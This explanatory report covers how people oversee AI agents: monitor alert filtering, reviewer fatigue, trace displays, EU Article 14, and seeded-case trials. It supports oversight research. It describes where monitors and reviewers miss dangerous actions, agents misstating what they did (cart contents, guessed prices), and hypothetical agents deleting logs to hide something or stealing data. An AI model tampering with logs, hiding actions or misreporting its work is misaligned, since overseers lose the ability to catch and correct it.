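Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the same trade-off in a real system. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a second filter, which re-examined the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. If a person spent six minutes on each flagged action, the work would fall from 85 hours to 4. But in a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

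Removing whole types of alert is another option. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, cutting about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. That suggests the alerts had little influence, although a small number of harmful prescriptions might not show up in this comparison.

The three reviewers could also rush through all 443 alerts in 18 hours, at 2.4 minutes each. If they confirm 80% of true alerts when they read carefully, they would catch 32 of the 40 harmful sessions in the ranked list. To catch as many by rushing, they would have to confirm 32 of 45 true alerts, or 71%, in less than half the time per alert.

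*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer checking 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, so they can't show the best cutoff for a real team.

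Ranking alerts by likelihood alone would also put likely minor problems above less likely but serious ones. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend concentrating monitoring where the stakes are highest. A queue can apply the same principle by ranking alerts by likelihood multiplied by harm. If leaked customer records are 100 times as harmful as a wasted computing bill, a 5% chance of a leak scores 5 (0.05 × 100) and a 60% chance of a wasted bill scores 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so the reviewer should open the possible leak first.

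## What have studies of people overseeing AI agents found about the display?

Researchers have begun to directly study people checking the work of AI systems, so designers no longer have to rely only on research from radiology and aviation. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 looked at what these people need on the screen, but only two measured whether people found errors.

| What people checked | Who checked it | Measured performance | Participants' own views |
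|---|---|---|---|
| A web agent's answers | 12 employees of a technology firm in each of three studies | Accuracy and time | Confidence and preferred display |
| A coding agent's programs | 36 people who knew Python | Defects fixed, time and checks carried out | Confidence and thoroughness |
| An AI learning assistant's chats with students | 8 university tutors | None | What made the work worthwhile or dull |
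| An AI system's exam marks | 12 people with grading experience | None | What they wanted in a display |

Almost everyone in these studies checked work that no monitor had flagged. The closest thing to an alert was in the coding study, where a failed test came with a comment explaining the fault.

### Small errors in a long list of steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's trace, which consists of the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

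In the first of their three studies, 12 people ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

Many of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser had only two.

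Participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but found the trace long and repetitive when they returned. The study tested only one display, so it can't show how many of the errors a better one would have prevented.

### Steps, sources or requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work:

- A flowchart of the agent's main actions in order.
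- A citation summary, which explained the answer in a short text. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
- A specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each summary, and could always open the full trace. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

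| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers, of 23 | 9 (39%) | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
| Correct judgements of right answers, of 12 | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 12 (100%) |
| All correct judgements, of 35 | 20 (57%) | 22 (63%) | 27 (77%) |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (lower is better) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

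Participants in this study did not rate their confidence. They ranked the full trace last for general preference, at 3.00, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

People were most accurate with the specification, but each summary was tested on its own set of tasks, so some tasks may have been easier. People also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with it and went back to the full trace more often.

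The flowchart's poor result fits the reasons participants gave for accepting wrong answers. They often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one said that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. To price the aquarium passes, an agent should look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart box labelled "Find youth price" could look the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

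Supporting evidence could create the same misplaced trust. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Leaving out the agent's steps caused problems too. Some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step, and some felt lost with the specification because it didn't present the facts in the order the agent had found them.

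### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. A tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a question mark meant the result was unknown.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts again follow from the published figures.

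| | Full trace | Trace with linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
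| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People recognised the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. People recognised wrong answers about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

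The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That difference disappeared with the new display, which would make it harder for an organisation to find mistakes by rechecking its reviewers' least confident decisions.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, but a reviewer with a long queue might not do that.

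Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a display. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of interactive evidence for checking a web agent's answers, also reports shorter checking times. But its timing analysis covers only the 88 trials in which participants submitted a correct answer, so it can't show whether people also reached wrong conclusions faster.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

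A reviewer can feel careful, and look careful, without finding the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues separate these with three terms:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. The researchers asked participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running it with new inputs, or asking the agent questions.
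- Effective oversight is whether the checking finds and fixes the problem.

Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short functions. For two of them, the agent's code was correct. For another two, it had a defect that made the built-in tests fail. For the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

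Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Three of the six tasks show how little confidence had to do with success:

| Task | Silent defect | Check that would reveal it | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges back-to-back classes | Enter one class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
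| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | Check one person into two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | Enter a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use them to find the most careful reviewer.

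Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt to check a silent defect got:

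| Stage | Tasks that reached it, of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the built-in tests | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages, which gives the total of 28.

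Almost all participants checked something, but many checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. Even a check of the right part of the program could miss the defect. In the charges task, for example, entering a cancelled charge tests the arithmetic but doesn't reveal that the program ignores refunds.

Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the 36 where they didn't. Reviewers might not do as well if a monitor gave them the evidence, because better programmers were probably more likely to produce it themselves. In five tasks, participants had the revealing result in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

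After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised defects more often, though they didn't check more often and their confidence stayed about the same. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

Seeing a failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after one with a failed test, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence.

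Participants could take a pass on the built-in tests to mean more than it did, as they could with an all-clear from a monitor. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that professionals do this too, with some of the 17 experienced developers they interviewed treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence of developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. In the log case, that would mean reading "free disk space" in the plan and never checking which files the agent deleted.

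### What overseers ask for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes the 2025 workshops on exam marking, in which researchers asked people what they wanted from a display. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves, then decided that this was inefficient.

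The four groups then designed displays on paper. All of them wanted ways to sort or group the answers, for instance to find students who had only just failed. Three added the AI system's certainty. Two left out the "accept" button for individual answers, partly because it encouraged them to go back to marking everything. Removing the button might also reduce approval fatigue, but nobody built these displays or tested whether people would find more errors with them.

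In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The 159 students on the statistics course produced 2,493 interactions. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, and found the work repetitive.

In week 9 the researchers added new features, and the tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback, but the tutors still doubted that their reviews made much difference. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

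The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what counted as a mistake. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a display can make a standard visible, but that somebody in charge has to set it. For example, a reviewer can't judge the alert "Hint gives away too much" unless the teaching team has decided how much a hint may reveal.

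These preferences matter because a reviewer who finds the work pointless may stop paying attention. But preferences are a poor substitute for measuring errors. The loan specialists described earlier most often chose to see the full score, although they made better decisions with a simpler message.

### What to show beside an alert

These studies suggest four things that a reviewer should be able to see beside an alert such as "Step 41: possible log tampering":

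| Beside the alert | In the log case | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The original action | The delete command and the list of files it removed | Inferred from errors that people missed when they relied on the agent's account |
| The surrounding steps | The disk filling up before step 41, and a link to the agent's earlier commands | Inferred from participants' comments, since every display gave access to the full trace |
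| The user's instruction | "Find out why the test server keeps failing", with any rule about deleting logs | Tested as part of the linked specification, which did not help people recognise more wrong answers |
| A check that could prove the alert wrong | Whether the agent deleted the largest folders first | Inferred from the coding study, in which participants had to think of their own checks |

None of the four has been shown to improve people's judgement of alerts. The user's instruction has the most direct evidence, but the display that included it also differed in several other ways, so its separate effect is unknown.

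The display should take the original action from the system's own records where possible. A reviewer who sees only the agent's statement that it "removed temporary files" is in the same position as the participant who believed the trace about the pizza order. The list of deleted files would let her see that some of them were logs.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agents that use software tools, includes a form that shows human reviewers the user's request, the relevant policy, the disputed steps, the agent's actions and their results, and the state of the system before and after. The automated judges' verdicts come last, which might reduce anchoring for reviewers who read the form in order. The form is a design example and is not evidence that reviewers do better with it.

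In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that groups each user demand with the agent's actions and responses, and links them to the original records. They gave the tool's output to language-model monitors and asked them to find decisions that a user should check. Across eight models, the monitors usually identified these decisions and located the evidence better with this output than with the original records. The experiments did not test whether the tool helped people make better decisions.

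In the final web-agent study, participants liked the links between requirements and steps but found the amount of information overwhelming. A designer could show the action and the instruction next to the alert and keep the surrounding steps one click away, though no study has tested this arrangement.

The check needs to be specific. "Review the session carefully" would leave the reviewer to work out what to look for, and many of the coding participants got that wrong. In the log case, the display could list the deleted folders in order of deletion, with their sizes, so that the reviewer could see at once whether the agent was probably just freeing space. She would still have to read step 23 even if it was.

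## How can an organisation test whether its alerts work?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no test of how well they do it. Chemical plants and airports have worked on such tests for much longer. An organisation that oversees AI agents could borrow some of their methods, although these were not designed for reading transcripts.

### What the law requires

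The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The company that makes the system can build oversight measures into it, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
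- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms the new dates. Many AI agents, perhaps including the coding agent in the log case, may not count as high-risk.

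Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak goal because, as Vicente and Matute found, people can notice that software makes mistakes and still follow many of them. A company could teach every reviewer about the bias and still not know how often they follow false alerts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also describes responsibility for reducing the bias as unevenly split between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. That could matter because the bias would appear in how the deployer's reviewers handle alerts, which the provider may have no way to measure.

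A European standard may add further requirements. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on interventions triggered by alerts and another on testing for automation bias. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 with a comment deadline of 7 October, so the requirements could still change.

### An alarm has to call for a response

*Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA-18.2, 2016), an International Society of Automation standard for plants such as refineries, defines an alarm as a signal that tells the operator about "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the safety consultancy exida, blames alarm overload partly on plants that use the alarm display for everything an operator might need to know. According to exida's *To be an alarm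 or not to be*, a signal that the operator only has to acknowledge should not be an alarm.

The standard defines "alert" narrowly as a notice of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm. According to the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, an alert in IEC 62682, the international standard on the same subject, concerns a condition that can need evaluation "when time allows".

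Before a plant adopts an alarm, its engineers document the cause, the consequence and the operator's action, as ISA explains. The same exercise works for a monitor of AI agents:

| | "Customer records going to an outside server" | "Review step 41" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent has started an upload | The step looks unusual |
| Consequence of no response | The records leave the company | Unknown until someone reads the step |
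| Response | Pause the session, then read it | Read the step |
| Time allowed | Seconds | None set |
| Term in ISA-18.2 | Alarm | Alert |

"Review step 41" calls for an action, but it may not matter whether the reviewer reads the step now or tomorrow. The alert could qualify as an alarm if the organisation set a deadline, such as requiring someone to read the step before the agent's changes go live. Without a deadline, the rule implies that the alert belongs in a separate list that doesn't interrupt anyone. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers such messages. An alert that names the problem isn't necessarily an alarm either, since "Excessive computing cost" might be able to wait until morning.

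Filling in such a table can expose alerts that nobody knows how to answer. It can't show whether reviewers answer the others correctly.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their daily work reveals little about whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore test screeners during normal shifts with threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a bomb, gun or knife, to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags.

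A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. A screener who does not respond to a fake threat within a set time gets a message saying they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

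*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. The system recorded each fake threat as a hit or a miss, but it provided no usable count of false alarms because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Systems that show a complete pre-recorded bag can include harmless bags and so measure false alarms too.

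A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some fake threats are much easier to spot than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A score used to decide whether someone needs retraining should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. In the last half-year, most screeners scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 fake threats per screener, more than any screener had seen. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

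An overseer of AI agents who reads 60 alerts a day, 3% of them seeded, would need about 11 working weeks to reach 100 seeded cases. The right number of cases for transcripts could be quite different.

Screeners' TIP scores predicted how well they caught real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, auditors tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, the odds of catching the item were almost 50% higher. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation in one set of data but not in another.

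It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better. TIP is meant to counter the tendency to miss rare targets, and hit rates at the airport rose over the four years. But training, staff selection or familiarity with the same images could explain the rise, and the study had no comparison group working without TIP.

### Where seeded cases mislead

Fake threats can be too easy to detect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's threat image projection (TIP) system. Screeners found a fake threat more easily when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but excluding such images would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding simple bags, which a terrorist would probably avoid, had a larger effect, lowering the detection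 rate by about 10 percentage points.

A seeded agent session could have both faults. Reviewers might recognise it by a username that doesn't exist in the company, or find the theft easily because the session has 10 steps when real ones have 300. Seeding also makes problems more common than they really are, and people miss more problems when they are rare, so the measured miss rate is likely to be lower than the real one. It can still be useful for comparing two displays or following one display over time. It can also show when reviewers tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study of TIP data in which screeners under high workload started to miss more after ten minutes.

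Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. They also point out that TIP tests only how well screeners read images, whereas covert tests can include manual searches. Similarly, a seeded transcript tests whether a reviewer recognises a theft, but only a live exercise with an agent in an isolated test environment would show whether she can stop one in time.

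### A trial of two formats

Seeded cases make it possible to compare alert formats in ordinary work. The organisation would assign its reviewers at random to attention alerts or classification alerts from the same monitor, with the same threshold. Both groups would see the step, so the formats would differ only in the category. The seeded cases would include every way in which the monitor can succeed or fail:

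| Case | What happened in the session | Attention group sees | Classification group sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The agent deleted logs to hide something | "Review step 41" | "Step 41: possible log tampering" |
| Misnamed | The agent deleted logs by mistake, and the company needed them | "Review step 41" | "Step 41: possible log tampering" |
| Wrong | The agent deleted logs that nobody needed, to free space | "Review step 41" | "Step 41: possible log tampering" |
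| Absent | The agent stole data, and the monitor missed it | No alert | No alert |

The trial also needs harmless sessions without alerts, or reviewers would soon learn that every unflagged session contains a theft. The two groups see the same thing when the alert is absent, but their results could still differ, because people who had come to trust the named alerts might read unflagged sessions less carefully.

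The organisation would count misses separately for each kind of harmful case, count false alarms on harmless cases, and time every review. It could then use hits and false alarms together to distinguish better judgement (discrimination) from greater readiness to report (criterion). A review should count as a hit only if the reviewer identifies the harmful action. Otherwise, a reviewer who misread an innocent step in a harmful session would get credit for catching the problem.

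Reviewers should also judge a set of sessions without alerts before the trial, and a matching set several weeks into it. The first set provides the baseline for measuring over-reliance. Comparing the second set with the first shows whether working with an alert format has changed how well reviewers judge without it. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated the software's errors after its labels were removed, and a trial that ended with the last alert would miss this effect.

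An organisation choosing a display for its own staff should test it on those staff, even if they already know what the monitor looks for. Reviewers without that knowledge are needed for a scientific comparison of the formats.

### How many seeded cases are enough?

Suppose that reviewers miss 20% of seeded problems with one format and 30% with the other. The number of cases needed for each format to detect this difference is

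n = [z(97.5%) + z(80%)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and z is the function used earlier for d′. The 97.5% comes from a significance level of 5%: if the formats were equally good, the trial would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, half of it in each direction. The 80% is the power, or the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these numbers,

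n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The trial therefore needs about 580 seeded problems in total. Distinguishing 20% from 40% would take only about 80 per format, but 20% from 25% would take about 1,090. Each question needs its own sample, so to compare the formats on right, misnamed and absent alerts, the organisation would need 870 problems per format, 290 of each kind.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and they aren't if one careless reviewer judges many of them. The usual correction multiplies n by

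1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per reviewer, and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (all hits or all misses). If ρ is 0.05 and each reviewer judges 29 cases, the multiplier is 2.4, and the trial would need about 700 judgements per format, from 24 reviewers.

Adding more cases can't make up for having too few reviewers. The eight reviewers in the earlier queue example would give four per format. However many cases they judged, each group of four would produce the equivalent of at most 4 / 0.05 = 80 independent results. With ρ = 0.05, a trial needs at least 15 reviewers per format.

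A small team could instead have everyone use both formats, in random order, so that differences between reviewers largely cancel out. But those who started with the named alerts would remember the categories in the second half, which could make the formats look more alike than they are. Several organisations with the same monitor could also pool their reviewers. In any design, the sessions should vary, because results from 48 reviewers who all saw the same unusually obvious theft may not apply to other thefts.

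### Why routine records can't replace the test

Organisations already collect figures that look like measures of oversight, such as how many alerts reviewers dismiss. Suppose two reviewers each work through the earlier queue of 443 alerts, of which 45 are true:

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed | 43 | 43 |
| Alerts dismissed | 400 | 400 |
| True alerts confirmed | 40 | 4 |
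| True alerts dismissed | 5 | 41 |

The organisation's records contain only the first two rows, which are identical. To fill in the other rows, the organisation needs to know which sessions were harmful, and seeded cases provide that knowledge. Counts of the actions users approve have the same weakness.

Response times are just as ambiguous. A quick decision may come from an expert who knew what to check or from someone who didn't read the transcript, and a slow one may mean careful work or confusion. Confidence is also unreliable, since the coding participants described earlier were usually confident about the defects they had failed to fix.

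Records of how reviewers handle alerts also leave out every problem that the monitor missed.

An organisation can still use routine figures to decide when to look more closely. If the average reading time falls from six minutes to two, checking how reviewers handled the seeded cases from those weeks can help show whether they have become more efficient or have stopped reading.
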